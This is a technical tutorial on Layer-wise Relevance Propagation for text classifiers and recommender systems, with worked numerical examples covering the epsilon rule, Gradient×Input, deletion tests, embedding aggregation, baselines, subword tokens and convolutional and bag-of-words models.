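# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Text Models and Recommender Systems

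## How relevance propagation works, and what text and recommendation models take as input

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network by calculating how much each part of the input contributed to one output score. A neural network is a function that computes its output through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Suppose a network that sorts film reviews gives one review a score of 6 for the class "positive". LRP divides that 6 among the words of the review, and each word's share is its relevance. A word that lowered the score has negative relevance.

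The method comes from image classification. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to know which pixels in each image counted for or against the presence of an object, and by how much. Their procedure works on an already trained classifier and needs no labels for individual pixels. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, already cited work that used it to find the relevant words in text documents. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a summary from Fraunhofer HHI, where several of the developers work, lists extensions to recurrent networks and to clustering.

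The literature on text is large and still active. Recommender systems, which choose products or films to show to a user, have received far less attention. The published work on them consists mainly of a 2018 workshop paper on product images and a 2021 study of two online shops.

### The basic rule and conservation

The simplest case is a model with no hidden layers, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs:

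$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_i$ is the weight that the model learned for it, and $b$ is a constant term called the bias. The sum shows what each input added, so $R_i = w_i x_i$ is a natural definition of relevance. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues, 2021) starts from this case and notes that the relevances add up to the score apart from the bias, that their signs have a meaning, and that they depend on both the model and the input.

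A deep network stacks many such sums and puts a non-linear function after each. For a neuron $j$ that takes its inputs from the neurons $i$ in the layer below, the computation is

$$z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j)$$

where $x_i$ is now the output value of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$, $z_{ij}$ the contribution of $i$ to $j$, and $b_j$ the bias of $j$. The total $z_j$ goes through the activation function $g$. A common choice for $g$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero.

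LRP first runs the network forward in the usual way. It then sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron equal to that neuron's score, sets the relevance of all other output neurons to zero, and works backwards. At each step the relevance $R_j$ of an upper neuron is already known and the task is to split it among the neurons below. If $R_j$ were equal to $z_j$, the contributions $z_{ij}$ would themselves be the answer, as in the weighted sum. In general the two differ, because $R_j$ also depends on what the layers above did with the neuron's output. Bach and colleagues therefore rescale every contribution by the same factor, $R_j / z_j$:

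$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The quantity $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the part of $j$'s relevance that goes to $i$. A neuron usually feeds several neurons above it, and its relevance $R_i$ is the sum of the parts it receives from all of them. Later papers also call this basic rule LRP-0.

For example, suppose a single output neuron has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −1, and bias 1. The inputs contribute 6 and −1, so the total with the bias is 6 − 1 + 1 = 6, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. With $R_j = 6$, the first input receives (6/6) × 6 = 6, the second receives (−1/6) × 6 = −1, and the bias receives the remaining 1. If the same neuron were in a hidden layer and had a relevance of 3, these amounts would halve to 3, −0.5 and 0.5.

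The activation function $g$ does not appear in the rule. A neuron passes down whatever relevance it has, and $g$ matters only through $x_j$, which helps determine how much relevance the neuron gets from above. Bach and colleagues justify this for functions that rise steadily and pass through zero, such as the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Functions that do not pass through zero cause problems, as the comparison with gradients below shows.

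Conservation means that relevance sums to the same total in every layer, from the output score down to the inputs, apart from what the biases absorb. Under the basic rule, the inputs to one neuron together receive $R_j (1 - b_j/z_j)$, which in the example is 6 × (1 − 1/6) = 5. One can leave the bias's relevance where it is or spread it over the inputs afterwards. One can also drop the bias from the denominator, as Bach and colleagues do in the first illustrative formula of their paper. The inputs in the example would then receive 7.2 and −1.2, which sum to exactly 6 only because the rule attributes the bias's contribution to the inputs.

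Conservation is weak evidence that an explanation is right, because wrong explanations can satisfy it too. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that splits the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. Applied to the same neuron, the rule gives the inputs about 5.14 and 0.86. These still add up to 6, but the second input now appears to support a score that it in fact reduced.

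### The epsilon rule

The basic rule divides by $z_j$, and this number can be close to zero when large contributions cancel. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 5 and −4.99, no bias, and a relevance of 1. The total is 0.01, so the inputs receive 500 and −499. The epsilon rule adds a small positive number $\varepsilon$, the stabiliser, to keep the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

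The factor $\mathrm{sign}(z_j)$ is 1 when $z_j$ is zero or positive and −1 when it is negative, so the stabiliser always moves the denominator further from zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two inputs receive about 45.5 and −45.4. These now sum to about 0.09, and the stabiliser absorbs the other 0.91 of the relevance.

For the neuron with inputs 2 and 1, whose total is a comfortable 6, the effect depends on how large $\varepsilon$ is:

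| $\varepsilon$ | First input | Second input | Bias | Absorbed by the stabiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 5.999 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 5.14 | −0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.34 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 5.66 |

Within one neuron, the ratio between the inputs stays at 6 to −1 throughout. The amount this neuron passes down compared with its neighbours changes, because neurons with weak or contradictory contributions lose the most. Samek, Arras and colleagues describe the result as a sparser explanation. Researchers are free to choose the size of $\varepsilon$, and their choices vary widely. Samek, Arras and colleagues used 0.001 for the part of a model that processes written questions, while *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used 1 for the final layer of a classifier of tissue images.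 Because the same $\varepsilon$ can be negligible for one layer and large for another, a paper that reports "the epsilon rule" without the value has not fully specified its method.

There are many other rules. The alpha-beta rule, which is common for images, treats positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user choose the weight of each.

### Gradient×Input and sensitivity analysis

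The gradient of a score with respect to an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. Gradient×Input multiplies this rate by the value of the input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the worked neuron the gradients are 3 and −1, and multiplying by 2 and 1 gives 6 and −1, exactly the result of the basic rule. This is no accident. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, proved that the two methods coincide for networks with ReLU activations when $\varepsilon$ goes to zero and the denominator includes the bias. The core of the proof is a cancellation. Take an input $i$, a layer of hidden neurons $j$ and an output $k$ whose relevance equals its own total $z_k$. Applying the basic rule twice gives

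$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \cdot \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{z_k} \cdot z_k = x_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij} w_{jk}$$

For an active ReLU neuron, $x_j = z_j$, so both denominators cancel and the remaining sum is the gradient. An inactive neuron has zero output and zero gradient, so it contributes nothing to either calculation. The same argument extends to any number of layers.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that, in general, the epsilon rule with a negligible stabiliser is equivalent to Gradient×Input with the slope $g'(z)$ of each activation function replaced by the ratio $g(z)/z$ in the chain rule. For the ReLU, the slope and the ratio are identical. For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, so the methods differ but stay close when $z$ is small. The difference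 near zero is much larger for the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its value at zero is 0.5, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50 while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful results on networks with sigmoid activations, with relevance concentrated on a few inputs.

Their derivation also assumes that no neuron multiplies another, which is not true of gates in recurrent networks or attention in transformers. The equality still holds when neurons have biases. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state it for ReLU networks without biases, but the two methods also agree for the neuron in the worked example, which has a bias of 1. The biases need to be zero only for the relevance scores to sum exactly to the output score.

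For plain ReLU networks, then, Gradient×Input and the epsilon rule with a tiny $\varepsilon$ are effectively the same method, so comparing them does not test two different methods. Gradient×Input is also easier to compute. In a derivation for linear layers, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) argues that the gradient version involves no division, so it needs no stabiliser and avoids the noise or damping that an arbitrary $\varepsilon$ can introduce.

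When the conditions don't hold, LRP and Gradient×Input can give visibly different results. Samek, Arras and colleagues studied a model that answers questions about pictures and uses a gated recurrent network to process the question. For questions about whether two objects have the same shape, they counted how often each word ranked among the three most relevant. The most frequent word under LRP was "shape", with 5,534 appearances, while under Gradient×Input the most frequent were "object", "the" and "thing". This favours LRP only if the model relied on the word "shape". Ancona and colleagues warn against judging explanations by whether they seem right, since people tend to prefer explanations that match their expectations.

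Sensitivity analysis is an older technique that also starts from the gradient but keeps only its size, either $\lvert \partial f / \partial x_i \rvert$ or its square. For the worked neuron, the absolute values are 3 and 1, and the squares are 9 and 1. This method discards the gradient's sign and does not multiply by the input. If the first input were 0 instead of 2 and the neuron stayed active, that input's sensitivity would still be 3, although it would have contributed nothing. Samek, Montavon and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a scooter, where sensitivity analysis highlighted stretches of empty street because adding something like a motorbike there would have raised the score.

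Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between gradients and contributions with two investments, where capital after ten years equals 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 dollars in the second ends up with 115,000 dollars. The second investment has the larger gradient (10 versus 1.05), so the next dollar should go there, but the first contributed more of the final capital (105,000 dollars versus 10,000). LRP and Gradient×Input measure contributions.

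### What goes into a text classifier and a recommender

A pixel is already a number, and a larger number means a brighter point. Words have no such scale. A text classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, called its embedding. The following layers combine these vectors and produce one score for each class:

$$(t_1, \dots, t_n) \;\rightarrow\; (e_1, \dots, e_n) \;\rightarrow\; (f_1, \dots, f_C)$$

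where $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the tokens, $e_1$ to $e_n$ their embeddings, and $f_1$ to $f_C$ the scores of the $C$ classes. The model for questions about pictures, for instance, represented each word of the question by 32 numbers and chose among 28 possible answers. The backward pass of LRP ends at the numbers inside the embeddings, and researchers usually add these up to get one relevance per word.

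The pass can begin at any class, whether or not the model predicted it. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) describes relevance as evidence for or against one particular class. In the sentence "The acting was superb but the plot was dull", the word "superb" might receive positive relevance when the pass begins at the class "positive" and negative relevance when it begins at "negative". The pass usually starts from the raw class score, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

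A recommender takes data about a user and computes a score for every item it could suggest, and the service shows the highest-scoring ones. The data may be a profile with fields such as age and country, a list of past purchases, or just an identification number. Past items and identification numbers are as arbitrary as words, so the model turns them into embeddings too. A sequential recommender predicts a user's next action from the ordered list of past ones, so its input has the same form as a sentence, with items in place of tokens.

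Each item in the catalogue corresponds to a class in a text classifier. To explain why a shop recommended a tent, LRP starts from the tent's score and works back to the purchases or profile fields. Some recommenders instead take the user and a candidate item as two separate inputs and compare them, so the score depends on both.

### Testing relevance by removing inputs

Nobody knows the correct relevance of a word in a trained network, so researchers need an indirect check on faithfulness, which is how far the relevance scores match what the model relied on. The most common check is the deletion test, which removes inputs one at a time, from most to least relevant, and records the model's score after each removal. If the ranking is good, the model's score should fall quickly. Samek, Montavon and colleagues summarise the curve by an area that is larger when the score falls faster, and by this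 measure LRP did better than sensitivity analysis on photographs. The test can also start with the inputs that have the lowest relevance. When Ancona and colleagues removed the pixels with negative relevance from an image of a handwritten digit, the output went up, which suggests that negative relevance can point to real counter-evidence.

The leave-one-out score looks at one removal at a time:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ without input } i)$$

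Ancona and colleagues compute an input's leave-one-out score by setting that input to zero. For the worked neuron, this gives 6 for the first input and −1 for the second, the same values as LRP. But if the bias is 0 instead of 1, the output is 5, and removing the first input leaves a total of −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The first input's leave-one-out score is then 5, while its relevance is still 6. Leave-one-out scores also take more computation, because each input requires its own run of the model, whereas LRP needs a single backward pass.

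Redundant inputs create a harder problem. Suppose a classifier scores a review 1 if it contains "superb", "excellent" or both, and 0 otherwise. When both words are present, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 0, even though removing both would lower the classifier's score to 0. Gradients can fail in the same way, because once the classifier's score is at its maximum, a small change in either input has no effect and the gradient is zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) calls this problem saturation and notes that Gradient×Input does not solve it. In a ReLU network built to compute this score, the basic rule would assign the whole score to the bias.

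Ancona and colleagues proved that no method of the kind they studied can predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs, unless the model behaves like a weighted sum. One of their text models, a very shallow network applied to IMDB film reviews, did behave this way. It treated each word almost independently of the others, and all the methods gave equivalent results. Agreement between methods on such a model is weak evidence of how they would perform on a deeper one.

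Removing part of an input may also leave something unlike anything in the training data. Setting a word's embedding to zero may produce a vector that matches no word in the vocabulary. Deleting the word leaves a broken sentence, and deleting half of a shopping history may leave a customer unlike any real one. Neural networks often behave unpredictably on such inputs, so a drop in the score can reflect the loss of the word, the strangeness of what remains, or both. Sarpong and Commey list this as a known way attribution fails. They argue that defining "absent" is a modelling choice, because replacing an input with zero, an average value or a sample from real data will give different results. The leave-one-out score also has a built-in advantage in the deletion test when both remove inputs in the same way, because its top-ranked input is by definition the one whose removal lowers the score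 most.

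## From embedding coordinates to scores for words and items

A word or a product has no numerical value of its own, as a pixel does, so the backward pass ends at its embedding and assigns a relevance score to each coordinate. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to apply LRP to language, and it produced 300 of these scores per word. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out that such scores are hard to understand because embedding dimensions are not interpretable.

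The usual solution is to add them up. If $R_{t,d}$ is the relevance of coordinate $d$ of token $t$, and the embedding has $D$ coordinates, the token's relevance is

$$R_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D} R_{t,d}$$

Arras and colleagues compare this to grouping the red, green and blue components of a colour pixel.

For example, a linear classifier might multiply each word's embedding by the weights (1.5, −1) and add up the results, with no bias. If "good" has the embedding (2, 1), its coordinates receive relevances of 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 1 × (−1) = −1, which sum to 2 for the word. If "plot" has the embedding (0.4, 0.2), its coordinates receive 0.6 and −0.2, which sum to 0.4. The two word relevances add up to 2.4, which is the classifier's score for "good plot".

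The sum follows from the basic rule. A word can be written as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary word, with a 1 for the word itself and 0 everywhere else. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017), which presents a design for recommenders, treats the embedding layer as an ordinary fully connected layer on top of such a vector. LRP can therefore pass relevance down one more layer, to the one-hot vector. Its only nonzero entry contributed everything to each coordinate, so it receives all of each coordinate's relevance. For "good", the total is again 3 + (−1) = 2.

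### Sum, absolute value or square

Adding signed numbers lets them cancel. The table gives two more words to the same classifier and compares three ways of combining the coordinates.

| Word | Embedding | Coordinate relevances | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (2, 1) | 3, −1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| plot | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| dull | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5, −0.5 | −2 | 2 | 2.5 |
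| film | (2, 3) | 3, −3 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | | | 0.4 | 12.8 | 30.9 |

Only the first total equals the classifier's score for the four words, so taking absolute values or squares breaks conservation. It also removes the sign, so "dull" now appears to support the class. Squaring also widens the relative differences between words, raising the score of "good" from 5 to 25 times that of "plot". Taking the square root afterwards, which gives the Euclidean (L2) norm, returns the ratio to 5 without changing the ranking.

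Summing over coordinates gives "film" a score of 0, the same as a word with no effect, although one of its coordinates raised the classifier's score by 3 and the other lowered it by 3. In a deep network, a word can also score 0 because it supported the class through one hidden neuron and opposed it through another. Summing absolute values keeps the coordinates from canceling, but it ranks "film" first, even though removing the word would not change this classifier's score.

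Another reason to be careful with absolute values is that their sum depends on the axes of the embedding space, which are largely arbitrary. If we rotate all the embeddings and the weights together so that the first axis points along the weights, the classifier's scores and every word's plain sum stay the same. But the coordinate relevances of "film" become 0 and 0, so its sum of absolute values drops from 6 to 0.

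Arras and colleagues use the sum over coordinates for LRP. For sensitivity analysis, whose scores have no sign, they use the squared norm of the gradient. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) mention the same sum for LRP in their paper on *FIND*, a tool that lets people switch off faulty features of a text classifier. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, uses the dot product of a token's embedding and its gradient. This is Gradient×Input summed over the coordinates.

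Two studies of gradient methods give reasons to doubt the signed sum. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They correlated the scores of words in English sentences with the scores of matching words in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. Gradient×Input had a correlation of 0.06 when they averaged the coordinates, which ranks words exactly as the sum does, and 0.72 when they took the L2 norm. A method that discards the gradient's sign before combining the coordinates had a correlation of 0.57 with either the average or the norm, so the low correlation for averaged Gradient×Input seems to come from the signs.

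However, agreement between translations is an indirect sign of faithfulness, because a score that only picked out rare words would probably pass this test too. When Zaman and Belinkov removed the top-ranked words from English sentences, the predicted probability fell by 0.29 with the average and 0.31 with the norm. They attribute the small gap to noise, because removing words leaves unnatural sentences.

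In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used a more direct check. They planted artificial tokens in film reviews and Wikipedia comments and let these tokens determine the label. The trained models reached at least 99.7% accuracy on texts with planted tokens, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the predictions, so a good method should rank them highest.

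With one planted token, the Gradient×Input dot product ranked it first every time in an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates, but in only 29% to 59% of cases in BERT, a transformer, depending on the dataset. The L2 norm of the gradient found the token 99% of the time in BERT but only 37% of the time in the LSTM on Wikipedia comments. The norm combines the coordinates differently from the dot product and also skips the multiplication by the embedding. But averaging the coordinates of the same BERT gradient found the token only about 40% of the time, so the way of combining them has a large effect by itself.

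Neither study tested LRP, and in a transformer the LRP rules for attention and normalisation change the coordinate relevances before they are summed. The results still show that a sum can be a poor score when its parts are noisy. A norm is steadier because its terms cannot cancel, but it shows only which words mattered, and readers still need the sign to know which words counted against a class.

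### Zero as the absence of a word

Under the basic rule, an input of zero contributes nothing, so it receives zero relevance whatever its weight. An all-zero embedding is therefore a natural stand-in for a missing word, and Arras and colleagues delete a word in their experiments by setting its vector to zero.

A pixel value of zero physically means black, but the zero point of an embedding space is wherever training happened to put it. If we add 1 to both coordinates of every embedding in the example and subtract 0.5 per word through the bias, the classifier gives every text the same score as before. But "good" is now (3, 2) and receives 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, "plot" is (1.4, 1.2) and receives 0.9, and the bias receives −1. The relevance of "plot" has more than doubled, so moving the origin changes each word's sum even though rotating the space did not.

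Most of the debate about this choice concerns integrated gradients, which makes its reference point explicit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one and multiplies it by the difference between the two. The scores then sum to the model's output at the real input minus its output at the baseline. The paper suggests a black image as the baseline for pictures and the zero embedding for text, and recommends checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero.

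*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against an all-zero baseline because it could lie very close to the embedding of a meaningful word. It proposes the embedding of BERT's mask token instead, which stands in for hidden words during training and so should be about equally close to all words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured an output of 0.07 for a sequence of 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for 100 padding tokens, which fill up short texts to a fixed length. The outputs may differ because training had changed the padding token's embedding. With a single token, they were nearly the same (1.36 and 1.40).

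The evidence on the zero baseline is mixed. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found it the most reliable choice in tests that remove or keep the top-ranked words, though the baselines performed very similarly in some of these tests. In the planted-token experiments of Bastings and colleagues, replacing the zero baseline with the mask token raised BERT's success rate on long film reviews from 59% to 99%. For the LSTM, the zero baseline already reached 99% on the same data.

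LRP has no adjustable baseline because the proportional rule always measures contributions from zero. Using another reference without changing the rule requires shifting the embeddings first, as in the example above.

Words with embeddings near zero also get little relevance. A word at (0.02, 0.01) would receive 0.02 from the example classifier. This score reflects what the classifier did with the word, but it doesn't measure how important the word is to a reader.

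Some versions of LRP do give relevance to zero inputs. Arras and colleagues and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues split each neuron's bias equally among its $n$ inputs, so that the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$ becomes

$$z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij} + \frac{b_j}{n}$$

Suppose the example classifier has a bias of 0.8 and its input text has two words, or four coordinates. Splitting the bias equally adds 0.2 to each coordinate and 0.4 to each word. If "plot" becomes a zero vector, the classifier's score is 2.8, and the empty position still receives a relevance of 0.4.

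How the bias is handled affects whether padding receives relevance. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues padded or trimmed every document to 150 words, so a 20-word review has 130 padded positions. If these positions hold zero vectors, they receive no relevance when the bias is kept separate, but when it is split equally they can receive some if they feed a neuron that has relevance. A padding token with a learned embedding can receive relevance in either case, as a word can.

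*What is relevant in a text document?* describes giving unknown words zero vectors, then normalising the input by subtracting the mean of the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. This turns each zero into minus the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is zero only if the mean is zero. A word missing from the embedding table can therefore still get a nonzero score.

### From tokens back to words

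Many models split words into pieces. *DePass* (2025), a different attribution method, gives the example of "Catalonia", split by its tokenizer into "Catal" and "onia", and notes that the scores can be spread over the pieces. The tokenizer also determines the number of scores. In *ABLE*, two models given the same question can produce attribution lists of different lengths, so the lists can't be compared entry by entry.

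Summing the pieces' scores solves part of this problem and keeps the total unchanged. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) does this for SHAP values, which are also additive. The tokenizer's markers show where most words begin, but merged strings such as "tuesdayquoting" needed extra rules. Zaman and Belinkov similarly add the scores of the German "20" and "Uhr" and compare the sum with the score of the English "8pm".

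*Learning to Explain* (2026) instead uses the highest score among a word's pieces to compare with the words that human annotators marked. With signed relevance, this can give a word the wrong sign. If "un" receives −3 and "happy" receives 1 for the class "positive", the sum for "unhappy" is −2, but the maximum is 1, so the word appears to support the class.

Regrouping also discards detail that is sometimes the most interesting part. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) found high attribution on negative prefixes and suffixes that turned a word's sentiment negative, but not when the task was to recognise negation. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Turkish, where suffixes express much of the grammar. Stems carried the broad meaning and suffixes shifted the decision, and for identifying parts of speech, the endings for number, case and tense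 outweighed the stems. A single score per word would hide these differences, so it makes sense to keep the token scores and regroup only for display.

Transformers also add tokens that correspond to no word, such as markers for the beginning and end of a text, and these have embeddings and can receive relevance. If a heatmap leaves them out, the word scores it shows may add up to much less than the output score, and the reader can't tell whether the missing part went to the markers, the biases or the stabiliser. Each token's position in the sequence is a further input that needs its own treatment. Words beyond the model's length limit receive no score because the model never processed them.

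### Word counts, purchase lists and user IDs

Older text classifiers skip embeddings and describe a document by a long list with one entry per vocabulary word, holding a count or a weighted count. Each entry already stands for a word, so there is nothing to sum over. Absent words have an entry of zero and receive exactly zero relevance under the proportional rule. *What is relevant in a text document?* keeps this property for a linear support vector machine, a classifier that scores each class $c$ with a weighted sum, by sharing the bias only among the words that occur:

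$$R_i = w_{c,i}\, x_i + \frac{b_c}{D}$$

In this formula, $D$ is the number of non-zero entries. With a vocabulary of 70,631 words, an equal split over all entries would give most of the bias to words that are not in the document. Sensitivity analysis does not use the input's value, so it gives each word the score $w_{c,i}^2$ in every document, even documents that do not contain it.

A count model does not distinguish between occurrences of the same word. If "good" occurs once in "good acting" and once in "not good enough", the model has a single entry with the value 2, and LRP assigns it a single relevance. When a model takes a sequence of embeddings, LRP assigns a relevance to each position, so the two occurrences can have different relevances, even with opposite signs. Adding them gives a score for the word as a whole, but relevances with opposite signs can again cancel.

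A shop can describe a customer in the same way, with a 1 for every product they bought and a 0 for every other. Suppose a model scores a tent using a weight of 2 for having bought hiking boots and −3 for having bought a tent. A customer who bought boots but no tent gets a score of 2, and all of it goes to the boots. The missing tent receives zero, although the model would not have recommended a tent to somebody who already had one. Recoding the tent entry as "has not bought a tent", with a weight of 3 and a bias of −3, gives every customer the same score as before but assigns 3 to the missing tent and −3 to the bias.

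The zeros are also ambiguous. He et al. point out that a 0 doesn't necessarily mean the user dislikes a product, since they may never have come across it. Giving absent products no relevance at least avoids presenting missing information as a reason.

In the main version of their model, He and colleagues describe the user by nothing more than an identification number. The model turns this into a user embedding $p_u$, turns the product's number into an item embedding $q_i$, and computes a score from the two. Matrix factorisation, the older method that their design generalises, multiplies the embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adds the results:

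$$\hat{y}_{ui} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{u,k}\, q_{i,k}$$

If the user is (2, 1) and the tent is (1.5, −1), the score is 3 − 1 = 2, the same arithmetic as for "good". With the tent's embedding treated as fixed weights, LRP gives the user a relevance of 2. The explanation then reads: the shop recommended this tent because you are user 58,213. (How to divide a product between its two factors is a separate problem, which comes up in models that compare two inputs.)

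The customer's past purchases shaped the embedding during training, but they are not an input when the model computes the score, so the backward pass cannot reach them. No choice of rule or way of combining coordinates can change this. LRP explains only the prediction, not which purchases produced the embedding during training.

Other recommenders use the user's history directly when they make a prediction. Koren and Bell contrast models that place users and items in a shared space with item-item models, which predict a user's opinion of a product from that user's ratings of similar products. In the simplest item-item model, the score is a weighted sum of those ratings, so each rating contributes its own share of the score. A neural model can do something similar by computing the user's vector from the embeddings of past items each time it makes a prediction. The online-shop models that researchers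 have explained with LRP also take profile fields or past actions as inputs.

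## Bag-of-words and convolutional text classifiers

The first experiments with LRP on text used convolutional networks, which detect short phrases, and bag-of-words classifiers, which count words. Transformers have since largely replaced both. The older models are still a good place to start because they have few enough layers to trace relevance by hand from the output score to a single word.

### Following relevance through a convolutional network

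Arras and colleagues used a network with one convolutional layer. Its filters are sets of learned weights that slide along the text and cover $H$ neighbouring words at a time. For the window that starts at word $t$, filter $j$ computes

$$x_{j,t} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{\tau=0}^{H-1}\sum_{d=1}^{D} e_{t+\tau,d}\, w_{\tau,d,j} + b_j\Big)$$

where $e_{t,d}$ is coordinate $d$ of the embedding of word $t$. A max-pooling layer then keeps only the largest value that each filter reaches anywhere in the text, $x_j = \max_t x_{j,t}$. The score of a class is a weighted sum of these largest values plus a bias.

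For example, suppose a network has two filters that each cover two words, and its input is "the plot was not good":

| Window | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| the plot | 0 | 2 |
| plot was | 0.5 | 1 |
| was not | 1 | 0 |
| not good | 4 | 0 |

Max-pooling keeps 4 for filter A and 2 for filter B. If the class "negative" has weights of 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B and no bias, its score is 6 − 1 = 5.

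The backward pass starts with this 5. The output layer is an ordinary weighted sum, so filter A receives 6 and filter B receives −1. At the max-pooling layer, the winning position takes everything:

$$R_{j,t} = \begin{cases} R_j & \text{if } t \text{ is the position of the maximum} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All 6 units of relevance from filter A therefore go to the window "not good", and "was not" receives none. The convolutional layer then divides each window's relevance among its embedding coordinates in proportion to their contributions. If "not" contributed 3 of filter A's 4 and "good" contributed 1, they receive 4.5 and 1.5. If "the" contributed 0.5 of filter B's 2 and "plot" contributed 1.5, they receive −0.25 and −0.75. The word "was" is in no winning window and receives 0. The five word scores add up to 5.

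In this example, "good" counts as evidence for a negative review, which is correct for a filter that responds to "not good" but would puzzle a reader who saw only that word highlighted.

Arras and colleagues handle the stabiliser differently from the epsilon rule given earlier. They divide it equally among a neuron's $n$ inputs, just as they do with the bias:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij} + \frac{1}{n}\big(b_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)\big)}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

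The inputs' shares now add up to exactly $R_j$, so neither the bias nor the stabiliser absorbs any relevance. A very large $\varepsilon$ would spread relevance evenly over the inputs, whereas in the usual version it would shrink all their scores towards zero. Arras and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01.

The pooling rule ignores the window with the second-highest activation. If the review also contained "not great" and filter A gave that window 3.9, "not good" would still receive the full relevance of 6. But deleting "not good" would lower the score by only 0.15 through filter A, because "not great" would take its place. The relevance correctly shows which window supplied the pooled value, but it is a poor predictor of how much deleting that window would change the score.

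The rule also sends relevance along the same path that gradients take through a max-pooling layer. The near-equality of LRP and Gradient×Input in ReLU networks therefore holds for this network too, with small differences due to the relevance assigned to the biases and the stabiliser.

### The bag-of-words model and the newsgroup data

A linear support vector machine (SVM) on word counts has no hidden layers, so its score splits directly into the word relevances given in the previous section. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* also covers non-linear SVMs on bag-of-words features, but the text experiments used linear ones.

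*What is relevant in a text document?* compares such an SVM with three convolutional networks. The entry for word $w$ is its count in the document multiplied by

$$1 + \log\frac{1+N}{1+n_w}$$

where $N$ is the number of training documents and $n_w$ the number that contain the word. This weighting, known as TF-IDF, favours rare words. The factor never drops below 1, however, so a word as common as "the" can keep a sizeable entry.

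Both this paper and the earlier one by Arras and colleagues use 20Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups on subjects such as space, medicine and motorcycles. The task is to identify which group each post came from. There are 11,314 training posts and 7,532 test posts from a different period. The researchers removed the headers and cut each post to 400 tokens. The networks use fixed 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings from a separate model trained to predict words from their neighbours.

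| Model | Words per filter | Filters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | – | – | 80.10% |
| CNN1 | 1 | 600 | 79.79% |
| CNN2 | 2 | 800 | 80.19% |
| CNN3 | 3 | 600 | 79.75% |

The 2016 paper used only a CNN2-type network. All four models have nearly the same accuracy, so differences between their heatmaps don't result from one model being much better at the task.

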